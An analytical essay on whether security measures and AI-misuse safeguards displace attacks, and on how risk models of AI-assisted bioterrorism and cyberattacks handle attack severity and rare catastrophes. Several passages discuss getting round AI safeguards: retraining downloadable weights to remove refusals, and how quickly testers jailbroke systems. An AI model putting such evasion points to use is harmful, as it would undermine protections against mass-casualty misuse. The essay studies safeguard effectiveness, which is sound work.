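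*A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether American security measures after September 11 shifted attacks from targets inside the country to American targets abroad, and found no support for such a shift. The measures strongly affected targets both inside and outside the United States. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, meaning that protection extends beyond the places where the measures are applied.

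A later analysis, which START summarises, found that attacks on Americans abroad became deadlier after September 2001. Fatal attacks increased by 18 percent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, and by more including them, while the proportions that caused only injuries or no casualties fell. Among attacks on non-American targets, which served as a control, the proportion that were lethal did not change significantly. The researchers blamed American counterterrorism measures.

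The two findings are compatible, because the later analysis measured proportions. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks kill someone, and better security prevents 15 of the other 60. The proportion of fatal attacks rises from 40 to 47 percent, an increase of about 18 percent, although no more people have died. We would need the number of deaths, not just the proportion of fatal attacks, to tell whether Americans abroad were worse off.

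Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) counted deaths as well as attacks in their study of the West Bank Barrier, which Israel began building in 2002 to prevent suicide bombings. Israel completed sections at different times, so the researchers could compare attacks and deaths between 1999 and 2011 by their location relative to the finished sections. The barrier and the security operations around it prevented attacks and deaths, with little if any displacement. The study can't fully separate the barrier's effect from that of the operations, but its result is evidence against the idea that attackers always find an equally deadly alternative.

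How much attackers switch targets probably depends on how easily they can find a substitute. In a 2003 case from Turkey cited in an evidence review by START, stronger defences at the US embassy led an al-Qaeda cell to attack a British consulate, which was a similar target with weaker protection. A suicide bomber blocked by a completed barrier had to find a way around it, which was harder than choosing another target.

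### The dispute over bioterrorism risk

Biological attacks have been too rare to estimate substitution from history, so analysts have to model it. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment for 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into stages and gives a probability for each possible outcome at each stage. Some stages were the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and intelligence analysts supplied those probabilities too.

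The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised DHS's assessment for assigning random probabilities to terrorists' choices. Such probabilities suit natural disasters, but terrorists observe a country's defences and look for weaknesses, so the probability that they choose a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The Council recommended against using DHS's assessment for any decisions until the department had corrected this and other faults.

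In a hypothetical example, agent A would kill 1,000 people on average and agent B would kill 800. Analysts estimate a 70 percent chance that terrorists choose A, so the expected death toll of an attack is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 800 = 940. The government then buys a vaccine that reduces A's average toll to 100.

| How terrorists choose | Expected deaths before vaccine | After vaccine | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
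| Fixed probabilities, 70 percent A | 940 | 310 | 67 percent |
| Always the deadliest agent available | 1,000 | 800 | 20 percent |
| Always A, unaware of the vaccine | 1,000 | 100 | 90 percent |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine appears to prevent two thirds of the deaths, but if terrorists know about it and switch to B, it prevents only a fifth.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposes three kinds of model that calculate the terrorists' choice. One is a decision tree in which they pick whatever maximises expected damage, another uses game theory, and the third is an optimisation with three steps. First, the government chooses defences that minimise the worst expected damage. The attacker then sees them and picks the most damaging attack still possible. Finally, the government limits the damage with the resources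 it has already bought. The report acknowledges that this third model is very conservative. If the attacker wants something other than the most deaths, the defender does better than the model predicts.

DHS (2008) replied, in a review of the draft report, that its analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. It also objected that terrorists can't know which choices will kill the most people, since even the US government can't always predict this after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, and none exist. DHS's simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the assessment's priorities, and the specialists it consulted disagreed about whether event trees were suitable. DHS nonetheless promised in a public statement, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, to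 adopt the recommendations it found credible and substantiated.

DHS was right that a perfectly informed attacker is unrealistic, especially for biological weapons, whose consequences are hard to foresee. But its argument works best for ranking threats under existing defences. An analyst's probability may already reflect how terrorists respond to today's vaccines and border checks, but it can't reflect their response to a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. To estimate what a new safeguard would achieve, DHS would have to ask its analysts for new probabilities that assume the safeguard is in place, or calculate the response as the Council suggested.

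### Switching to another AI model

The obvious substitute for an AI model that refuses a request is another model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A person who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor requests or ban an account.

The tests of safeguards from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine one system at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed far longer to jailbreak the newer of two systems, but an attacker can use the older one as long as it is available. The newer system's stronger safeguard matters only if that system is more useful for the attack, or if the attacker doesn't know about the older one. FAR.AI's finding that testers could defeat some safeguards quickly and cheaply also suggests that an attacker refused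 by one system could often use another.

We can write the effect on total attacks as

fall in total attacks = r × (1 − s × k)

Here r is the fraction of attacks that the safeguard would stop if nobody switched models, s is the share of stopped attackers who switch to another model, and k is their chance of success with that model relative to the first. The values below are invented.

| Share who switch (s) | Relative chance of success (k) | Fall in total attacks if r = 90 percent |
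|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | – | 90 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 68 percent |
| 90 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 17 percent |

A developer can't estimate s or k from its refusal and jailbreak rates, because people who leave for another model disappear from its records. The risk models don't account for these departures either. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, assumes that the number of attempts is fixed. So a test showing that one developer's safeguard is hard to evade is not yet evidence that the safeguard reduces the total number of attacks.

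The values of s and k depend on what other developers do. Metal detectors reduced hijackings after airports throughout the United States installed them. If only one airport had installed them, a hijacker could have boarded somewhere else. Similarly, one developer's safeguard reduces total attacks most when that developer's model can give help that no poorly protected model can. Once a downloadable model offers the same help, k approaches 100 percent and the safeguard's effect depends on how many attackers fail to switch.

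Running and retraining a large downloadable model takes equipment and some technical skill, so novices may be more likely than other attackers to give up rather than switch to one. The remaining attackers would then be more skilled on average, and the mean severity of attacks could rise even though nobody planned a larger one. But if the downloadable model is less capable, some of them will have to settle for a smaller attack than they planned.

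## How AI misuse risk models treat severity

Models of AI misuse usually multiply the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per successful attack. They differ in how they treat harm per successful attack, and this affects how much a safeguard seems to achieve. If a safeguard stops mainly small attacks, or leads attackers to prepare larger ones, the average harm per successful attack rises. A model can reflect this only if it allows harm per attack to vary.

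### One damage figure for every success

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a template for a developer that wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. They write the yearly risk from one kind of attack as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of misuse attempts per year (here it is not the tail index).
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt, for example in deaths or in money.
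- t is the time a person invests in an attempt.
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the person invests time t.
- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how many people invest a little time and how many invest a lot.

The integral is the average probability of success over all attempts, so multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. Multiplying that by D gives the expected damage per year.

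The model accounts for safeguards by changing p(t). It takes the time an attacker would have needed with an unprotected assistant and adds the time red-teamers needed to evade the safeguards. A person who could have reached a 5 percent chance of success in three months might now need five, and many people give up before then. The developer then calculates R with the protected assistant, subtracts R for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with its limit.

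Because D has the same value throughout, the formula in effect assumes uniform stopping. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this by listing, as one of six assumptions, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. They add that some of the assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

D is a mean, so it can include the rare catastrophes in the tail even if it is constant. A constant D is also easier to defend here than in a model of all terrorism, because the safety case covers only one route to harm at a time and only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If that route ends with the release of one known pathogen, an extra month of work may raise the chance of success without changing the death toll.

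### Letting damage rise with time

Time could also affect how many people an attack kills. Someone who works for a year might produce more of an agent, prepare several releases or attempt a deadlier pathogen. D is then a function of time and moves inside the integral:

R = a × ∫ D(t) p(t) f(t) dt

How this changes the estimated benefit of a safeguard depends on how long people persist. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of the lone attackers who spend at least a month on a biological plot, 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six and 8 percent for a year. The estimate draws on past plots, a survey of forecasters and, as a rough check, data on how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

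Suppose 100 attempts roughly follow this pattern, and each month of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success. Suppose also that a safeguard makes every attacker spend four months finding a jailbreak that works for all later requests. The 1-point and four-month figures are invented.

| Time invested | Attempts | Successes without safeguard | Successes with safeguard | Fraction stopped |
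|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 68 | 1.36 | 0 | 100 percent |
| 4 months | 16 | 0.64 | 0 | 100 percent |
| 8 months | 8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 50 percent |
| 16 months | 8 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 25 percent |
| All | 100 | 3.92 | 1.28 | 67 percent |

The fall in expected damage is an average of the last column, with each row weighted by its number of successes without the safeguard times the damage per success. When damage rises with time, persistent attackers get more weight, and the safeguard stops them least often.

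| Damage per success | Fall in expected damage |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 67 percent |
| Proportional to time invested | 42 percent |
| Proportional to the square of time invested | 31 percent |

However steeply damage rises, the fall can't be smaller than 25 percent, the fraction stopped among the most persistent group.

A constant D also distorts the estimate of remaining risk, which the developer compares with its limit. If damage is proportional to time, the average successful attempt does 78 percent more damage after the safeguard than before it. A developer that kept using the old average would report only 56 percent of the remaining damage. The developer can avoid this by setting D to the damage that the most persistent attackers would cause, which makes the estimate err on the high side.

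The example depends on the safeguard causing a one-off delay. If it instead made every step take four times as long, everyone's chance of success would fall by 75 percent, and it wouldn't matter how damage varied with time. Finding a universal jailbreak that keeps working is like the one-off delay. However, the hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its models every 24 hours to close newly found jailbreaks, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. Frequent patching may therefore hinder persistent attackers as well as impatient ones, a benefit the original formula doesn't capture.

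### One death toll for all attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a single threat in much more detail. In it, individuals or groups of up to five people make a virus and release it to start an epidemic, which Righetti defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
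2. the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
3. the chance that they could also do it in practice, which includes getting past the screening of DNA orders and avoiding the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that the released virus causes an epidemic, about 20 percent
6. the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, with a 90 percent range from 100,000 to 10 million

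Righetti then considers a future AI system that makes two of the obstacles easier to overcome. With its help, the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make a virus as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. The estimates assume the developer has added no safeguards. The brackets show 90 percent ranges.

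| | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15 percent (0.02–1.4) | About 1.0 percent (0.15–13) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Both rows rise about sevenfold because the assumed death toll of an epidemic is the same in both columns. It is also the same for all types of attacker. Righetti divides people into those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else, and suggests that future work could use a separate death toll estimate for attackers from each group.

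This would matter because AI changes which group accounts for most of the risk. Multiplying Righetti's central values for each group gives the shares in the last two rows.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without and with AI | 20 and 40 percent | 1 and 11 percent | 0.1 and 1 percent |
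| Would try in a year, per million, without and with AI | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.03 and 0.06 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| Share of epidemics without AI | 74 percent | 19 percent | 6 percent |
| Share of epidemics with AI | 21 percent | 60 percent | 18 percent |

Trained biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, but they account for about three quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it.

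Suppose a safeguard returns the values for STEM graduates and others to what they would be without AI but does nothing to stop biologists. The number of epidemics falls by 75 percent, and so do expected deaths if all epidemics are equally deadly. If epidemics started by biologists killed five times as many people on average as other epidemics, expected deaths would fall by only 41 percent. If they killed ten times as many, expected deaths would fall by 26 percent.

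Nobody knows whether the biologists' epidemics would be deadlier. The toll may depend mainly on the pathogen, as it does in natural outbreaks, and Righetti takes the 2.5 million figure from research on natural epidemics. Righetti also assumes that a released virus has a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, whoever releases it. Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. The median answers from both sets of reviewers implied different chances for trained biologists and novices, which gives some support for modeling the two separately.

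The model lets AI change severity in one scenario, in which AI also helps attackers identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Righetti raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises by about a quarter, from 1.05 to 1.3 percent, while expected deaths nearly quadruple, from 14,000 to 52,000. A safeguard that blocked only help with choosing the virus would therefore look far less useful if it were judged by epidemics prevented rather than deaths prevented.

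### Means and medians

A 0.15 percent chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's headline figure is 2,000. The figures differ because 2.5 million is roughly a mean and 2,000 is a median.

Righetti describes most of the uncertain quantities with log-normal distributions. For a log-normal distribution whose 90 percent range runs from L to U,

median = √(L × U)

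σ = ln(U / L) / 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

A death toll between 100,000 and 10 million has a median of 1 million, a mean of about 2.7 million and a σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 1.4. The mean is much higher than the median because a few very deadly epidemics raise it.

The figure of about 2,000 deaths a year is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each of the six quantities, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. Expected casualties are a mean, though, so they should fully reflect the simulations with very high results. If the results are roughly log-normal, the 90 percent range from 146 to 35,000 implies a σ of 1.67, which makes the mean about four times the median. That gives about 8,000 expected deaths a year without the AI system and 58,000 with it, so the increase due to AI is about 50,000 deaths a year instead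 of the 12,000 that Righetti reports.

Survey medians cause a further problem because they can be inconsistent with one another. In the scenario with help in the laboratory and with planning, the expert reviewers' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen because the middle answers to two questions may come from different people. Across all 11 reviewers, the median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

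The mean also depends on how the modeller treats the most extreme outcomes. In Righetti's distribution, epidemics that kill more than 10 million people have a 5 percent probability but contribute 40 percent of the mean. Cutting the distribution off at 10 million lowers the mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million deaths, as Righetti shows in the instructions for reviewers.

Deaths from natural epidemics are even more concentrated in the largest events. Most of the sources that Righetti compares put the average death toll between 1 and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. But in the log-normal distribution, such epidemics contribute only about 3 percent of the mean. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the experts, might defend this lighter tail, because they thought a human-caused epidemic of that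 size was far less likely than the natural record implies. Righetti suggests that they may think such a virus is very hard to design. If they are wrong, the model leaves out much of the expected harm.

### Epidemics above a fixed size

Forecasting surveys often ask only whether an event will pass a certain size, which avoids estimating average severity. In a 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The central estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent with more capable AI. Righetti puts the survey's figure at about 2 percent for the scenario closest to the one in which AI helps with laboratory work and planning. The survey also covers laboratory accidents, which may be why its baseline is twice Righetti's.

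The yearly probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people is useful because it leaves out small attacks, so a safeguard can't lower it by stopping knife attacks or failed poisonings. But it counts an epidemic that kills 100,000 people the same as one that kills 100 million. Suppose death tolls above 100,000 follow a power law. With a tail index of 1.4, the mean is 350,000 deaths, so a 1.5 percent yearly chance gives about 5,000 expected deaths a year. With an index of 0.5 and tolls capped at a billion, the mean is about 20 million, and the same chance gives 300,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halved the probability might prevent about 2,500 deaths a year in the first case and 150,000 in the second. It might prevent fewer if the remaining epidemics were the deadliest ones.

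The Institute's 2026 follow-up linked a fivefold uplift in laboratory work to a twofold rise in the risk of an outbreak. Similarly, in Righetti's model, raising only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate fivefold, from 1 to 5 percent, makes an epidemic about 1.8 times as likely. The effect is limited because trained biologists account for most of the baseline risk, and their success rate stays the same. A safeguard that removed all of this uplift would therefore lower the chance of an epidemic by less than half.

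### Damage from cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues built nine cyberattack models at the risk-management organisation SaferAI. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per successful attack. Every factor, including damage, has a range instead of a single value, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them. Damage can also differ between scenarios, because each has its own kind of attacker and target.

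The models are still weak at estimating severity within a scenario. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack is probably fat-tailed and hard to elicit from experts. One reason is that people normally give a range, which doesn't determine the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic, for example, is 100,000 to 10 million. A log-normal distribution with 5 percent of outcomes below that range and 5 percent above it has a mean of 2.7 million. A power law with a tail index of 0.64 matches the same percentages, but its mean is about 7 million if no epidemic can kill more than a billion people. So even if an expert's range is exactly right, the modeller's mean could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

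Anterola and colleagues assign a fixed amount of damage to each of ten kinds of cyberattack, from $10,000 for a hijacked account to $10 billion for an attack that compromises systems across a country. They sort the attacks into five tiers by the attacker's skill. In their model, AI increases the number of attempts and, in the three lower tiers, the probability of success, but it doesn't change the damage per successful attack. They estimate that offering the public an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in additional harm a year. The number of additional successful attacks can also be calculated from their inputs.

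| Attacker tier | Additional successes per year | Damage per success | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low skill, high volume) | 2.28 million | $10,000–20,000 | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | 75,000 | $250,000–550,000 | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | 4,500 | $4 million | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | 1.6 | $50–500 million | $0.24 billion |
| 5 (states) | 0.003 | $3–10 billion | $0.01 billion |

The two lowest tiers cause 73 percent of the harm, mostly through phishing, common malware and fraudulent business emails. These attacks need little skill, so on these numbers a safeguard that stopped only amateurs would be worth having. Counting attacks would still exaggerate its effect, because stopping every attack in the lowest tier and no others would prevent 97 percent of the additional successes but only 39 percent of the harm.

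Anterola and colleagues warn that the 73 percent results from how they built the model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, and chose the inputs for the ten kinds of attack to add up to it. They also leave out the use of AI for defence, which they expect to work best against common attacks. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and those tiers would cause 40 percent of it instead of 73 percent.

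The estimate of harm from the most severe attacks also depends on a guess. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mostly attracts less skilled people to the hardest attacks, where nearly all of them fail, so the top two tiers add almost nothing to the increase in expected harm. No attack in the model costs more than $10 billion. If AI also created a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack, expected harm would rise by $10 billion a year, more than half of what the third tier contributes.

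This is the only one of the five works that gives numbers for how well access restrictions work against attackers of different skill. When only vetted users can reach the system, 0.1 percent of the additional harm from the lowest tier remains, compared with 9 percent of that from states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The number of additional successful attacks falls by 99.9 percent and the harm by 99.5 percent. Because the average damage per success quadruples, from about $29,000 to $117,000, estimating the remaining harm from the number of attacks alone would give a quarter of the true figure.

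For safety filters on a publicly available system, the model uses the opposite pattern, with filters preventing 40 percent of the harm from the lowest tier and 55 percent from states. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that experts evade safeguards far more easily than novices. Anterola and colleagues describe all of these values as their own assumptions, which independent audits would have to replace.

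### Why the same method gave no biological estimate

Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their method to biological attacks and concluded that the evidence couldn't support a numerical estimate. For cyberattacks, they can check all three factors against data from breach reports and counts of software vulnerabilities, tests in simulated company networks, and surveys of victims. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each factor, but there are no past attacks to check their estimates against.

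They therefore analyse only the probability of success, which they split into six stages from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. For acquiring and delivering the agent, an attacker may have several alternative routes. If there are two independent routes and each has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.1)² = 19 percent

A risk model that considered only one route would underestimate the risk. Existing tests of AI systems mostly cover choosing an agent and parts of enhancing it, where information is the main obstacle. Acquiring, preparing and delivering the agent depend more on physical materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers the whole chain, leaves room for AI systems to score higher and has been validated by several organisations.

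Righetti faced the same lack of attacks but produced a number using comparisons and expert judgement. Righetti reports that the reviewers' typical 90 percent range spans a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. An estimate this uncertain can help a government decide whether the threat deserves attention, but it can't show whether a safeguard cut expected deaths by 50 or 90 percent.

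Harm also adds up differently in cyberattacks and biological attacks. With more than 2 million additional successful cyberattacks a year, most of the modelled harm comes from losses that recur every year, so insurers and victim surveys could detect a large error. Nearly all the expected deaths from a biological attack would come from an event that happens in few years or none. Results from cyberattacks therefore don't carry over to biological attacks. Even if low-skill attackers do cause 73 percent of cyber harm, their share of deaths from pathogens could be very different. Financial losses are also a poor measure of casualties, since a costly data theft may kill nobody.

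The table compares how the five works represent severity and what each would need in order to show the effect of selective stopping.

| Work | Harm per success | Does it vary with the attacker? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | One average, D | No | Damage that depends on time invested, and estimates for skilled attackers |
| Righetti | One distribution with a mean of about 2.5 million deaths | No | A death toll and a stopping rate for each education group |
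| Williams and colleagues | More than 100,000 deaths, in the headline question | No | Forecasts for several sizes and kinds of attacker |
| Murray and colleagues | A range for each scenario | Yes, between scenarios | Heavier tails, and a stopping rate for each scenario |
| Anterola and colleagues | A fixed sum for each kind of attack | Yes | Measured stopping rates, and a distribution of damage within each kind |

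Most of these changes need no new mathematics. Righetti's model already calculates the risk from each education group separately, so giving each its own death toll would take two more inputs. Finding values for them would be harder, because no lone attacker has ever started an epidemic.

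## What years without a large attack can show

For common attacks, a developer or government can test a safeguard without relying on risk models, by introducing it and seeing whether fewer people die. But when attacks happen in few years or none, the number of deaths over a decade is a poor guide to the expected number, because most of the expected deaths come from events that don't occur in most decades.

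### Why the observed average is usually too low

The earlier example of conventional terrorism assumed 25 severe attacks a year and a power law with a tail that starts at 10 deaths, a tail index of 1.4 and a true mean of 35 deaths. Under those assumptions, in half of all years no attack kills more than about 130 people. The average in those years is about 23 deaths per attack, a third below the true mean. Rare years with a very large attack raise the long-run average to 35. A safeguard that did nothing could therefore seem to have made attacks less deadly after one ordinary year.

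The gap is much larger for a rare catastrophe. A 1.05 percent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people means about 26,000 expected deaths a year. But there is an 81 percent chance that 20 years will pass without one, which would make the observed average zero.

### How many quiet years it would take

In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic is 0.15 percent without AI and 1.05 percent with a future AI system that lacks safeguards. A perfect safeguard would return the risk to 0.15 percent. Suppose we want to learn from experience which of these two risks we face.

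If the yearly risk is λ and doesn't change, the chance of T years without an epidemic is e^(−λT). The quiet period favours the lower risk over the higher one by a factor of

e^(−0.0015T) / e^(−0.0105T) = e^(0.009T)

For this factor to reach 20, T has to be ln 20 / 0.009, or about 333 years.

| Years without an epidemic | Chance if the risk is 0.15 percent | Chance if the risk is 1.05 percent | Factor in favour of the lower risk |
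|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 percent | 90 percent | 1.1 |
| 50 | 93 percent | 59 percent | 1.6 |
| 100 | 86 percent | 35 percent | 2.5 |
| 333 | 61 percent | 3 percent | 20 |

For someone who first considers the two risks equally likely, ten quiet years should raise the probability of the lower one from 50 to 52 percent. A single epidemic would favour the higher risk by 7 to 1, and cancelling that out would take another 216 quiet years. The risk won't stay constant for nearly that long, because developers replace AI systems and their safeguards within months.

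When attacks are common, even a short period without one can be evidence that the rate has fallen. If a safeguard cut severe attacks from 25 a year to 2.5, seven weeks without one would favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

### Estimating a mean that the data haven't revealed

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for the extreme events missing from the record of war. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the death tolls to today's population. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War become about 228 million, and the disputed 13 million deaths of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China become about 390 million.

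A power law fitted to these tolls has a tail index of about 0.63, so its mean is infinite unless deaths have an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a finite mean in four steps:

1. Set an upper limit H of 7.2 billion deaths, the world's population in 2015, and a lower limit L of 145,000, where the tail begins.
2. Replace each death toll Y with a stretched value, Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)). Most tolls hardly change. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would go from 720 million to about 760 million, one that killed half would go from 3.6 to 5 billion, and one that killed everyone would become infinite.
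3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible relative of the power law, to the stretched values. They have no upper limit, so the standard methods for extreme events apply.
4. Convert the fitted curve back into real death tolls and calculate the mean, which is now finite.

They call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts above the lower limit it was 36.9 million deaths, 2.1 times the average of 17.7 million in the data. (Putting their reported parameters into their formula gives about 30 million, which would make the ratio 1.7.) With other lower limits, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. A later version of the study, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), says the true mean is probably at least three times the observed one.

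The estimate withstands errors in individual records fairly well. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and in over 99 percent of cases the fitted tail was still heavy enough for an infinite mean. However, they had hundreds of large conflicts to fit. Their method can correct an average that leaves out the worst events, but it can't estimate the tail for biological attacks, because there are no large attacks to fit.

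### The long peace

Cirillo and Taleb mainly disputed the idea that war has declined. Historians call the absence of war between great powers since 1945 the long peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker cited it in arguing more broadly that violence has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb reply that wars with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average. At that rate, there is a 47 percent chance of going 70 years without one. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion that naturally follows an extreme event. The same illusion can make a safeguard look more effective than it is if a government introduces it in response to an unusually deadly attack, since the following years would probably have been less deadly anyway.

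The answer depends partly on how we measure a war's size. *No peace in our time*, a forum post, objects that the long peace is more surprising if we adjust for population. In Cirillo and Taleb's adjusted figures, wars that killed the equivalent of 10 million people today were only 52 years apart on average. That lowers the chance of going 70 years without one to 26 percent, which is still too high for the gap to be strong evidence of a change.

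*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a 2018 analysis of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. Clauset defines a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated histories in which wars did not tend to become more or less deadly, by keeping the dates of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the record. In 62 percent of these histories, there was a period at least as long as the postwar one that had no more large wars than it did.

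If large wars continue at the postwar rate, we won't be able to distinguish the long peace from luck at the usual 5 percent significance level until about 2100. Even if there were no large wars at all, that date would come only a few decades sooner.

Spagat (2017) objects in *Pinker versus Taleb* that failing to find a change doesn't show that nothing changed. Spagat imagines a coin that lands heads in 250 of its first 500 tosses and 35 of the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses gives no reason to doubt that the coin is fair, since a fair coin would land at least this far from an even split about 40 percent of the time. For the last 50 tosses alone, that chance is less than 1 percent. Spagat also criticises Cirillo and Taleb for assuming that one process has generated wars since Boudica's revolt against the Romans, and for refusing to share their data.

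If the 24 large wars in Clauset's data had started at random times over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 would be about 10 percent. This is much lower than the 62 percent from Clauset's simulations because those looked for a peaceful period anywhere in the record, not just in the last 64 years. However, people single out the years after 1939 because the largest war had just begun, so the 10 percent figure overstates the evidence for a change.

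One solution is to let an algorithm choose the dates. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) did this in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* and found changes around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and around 1994. They first tried various methods on artificial data in which alpha rose from 2.05 to 2.55 halfway through 600 events. Most did not find exactly one change, although a change of that size would greatly reduce the number of very large events.

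Pinker and Spagat think we should look beyond the dates and sizes of wars. Spagat compares the long peace to a losing team that starts to win right after hiring a new coach and several good players. It would be foolish to forecast the team's next season from its scores alone. Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, notes that conscription and military spending as a share of GDP have fallen and that conquest of territory has almost disappeared. For an AI safeguard, the corresponding evidence would come from testing whether it stops capable people and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

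Pinker also concedes that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. In that case, the number of wars could fall without expected deaths falling.

### Australia's gun laws

We can learn much more from a few decades of mass shootings, because these attacks happen more often. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia then banned semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns for civilians, and over a million firearms were eventually scrapped. In the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, there had been 13 shootings that killed at least five people, not counting the attacker, according to the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018). There were none in the next 22 years. At the old rate, there would have been about 16. The public health researcher Simon Chapman and colleagues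 put the odds against this happening by chance at 200,000 to 1.

Samara McPhedran, another Australian researcher, suggested that the gap might be a return to normal after an unusually bad decade. The longer record gives this some support. InQueensland's *Why are we so deeply distressed by mass killings* (2024) cites a study that found 14 mass shootings between 1964 and 2014. If both counts use similar definitions, 13 happened in the 18 years before the reform took effect and one in the other 33 years. Chapman and colleagues calculated their odds by comparing the years after 1996 with a period that may have been exceptional.

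The criminologist Gary Kleck argued that mass shooters don't use the full firepower of semi-automatic weapons, so they could kill as many people with guns that are still legal. In *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms Halted Mass Shootings for 22 Years*, Chapman and Alpers reject this and accuse Kleck of redefining mass shootings to avoid their conclusion. Ramchand and Saunders review the evidence in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They find that the strongest studies are consistent with the law having reduced mass shootings, but note that these shootings were already declining before 1996.

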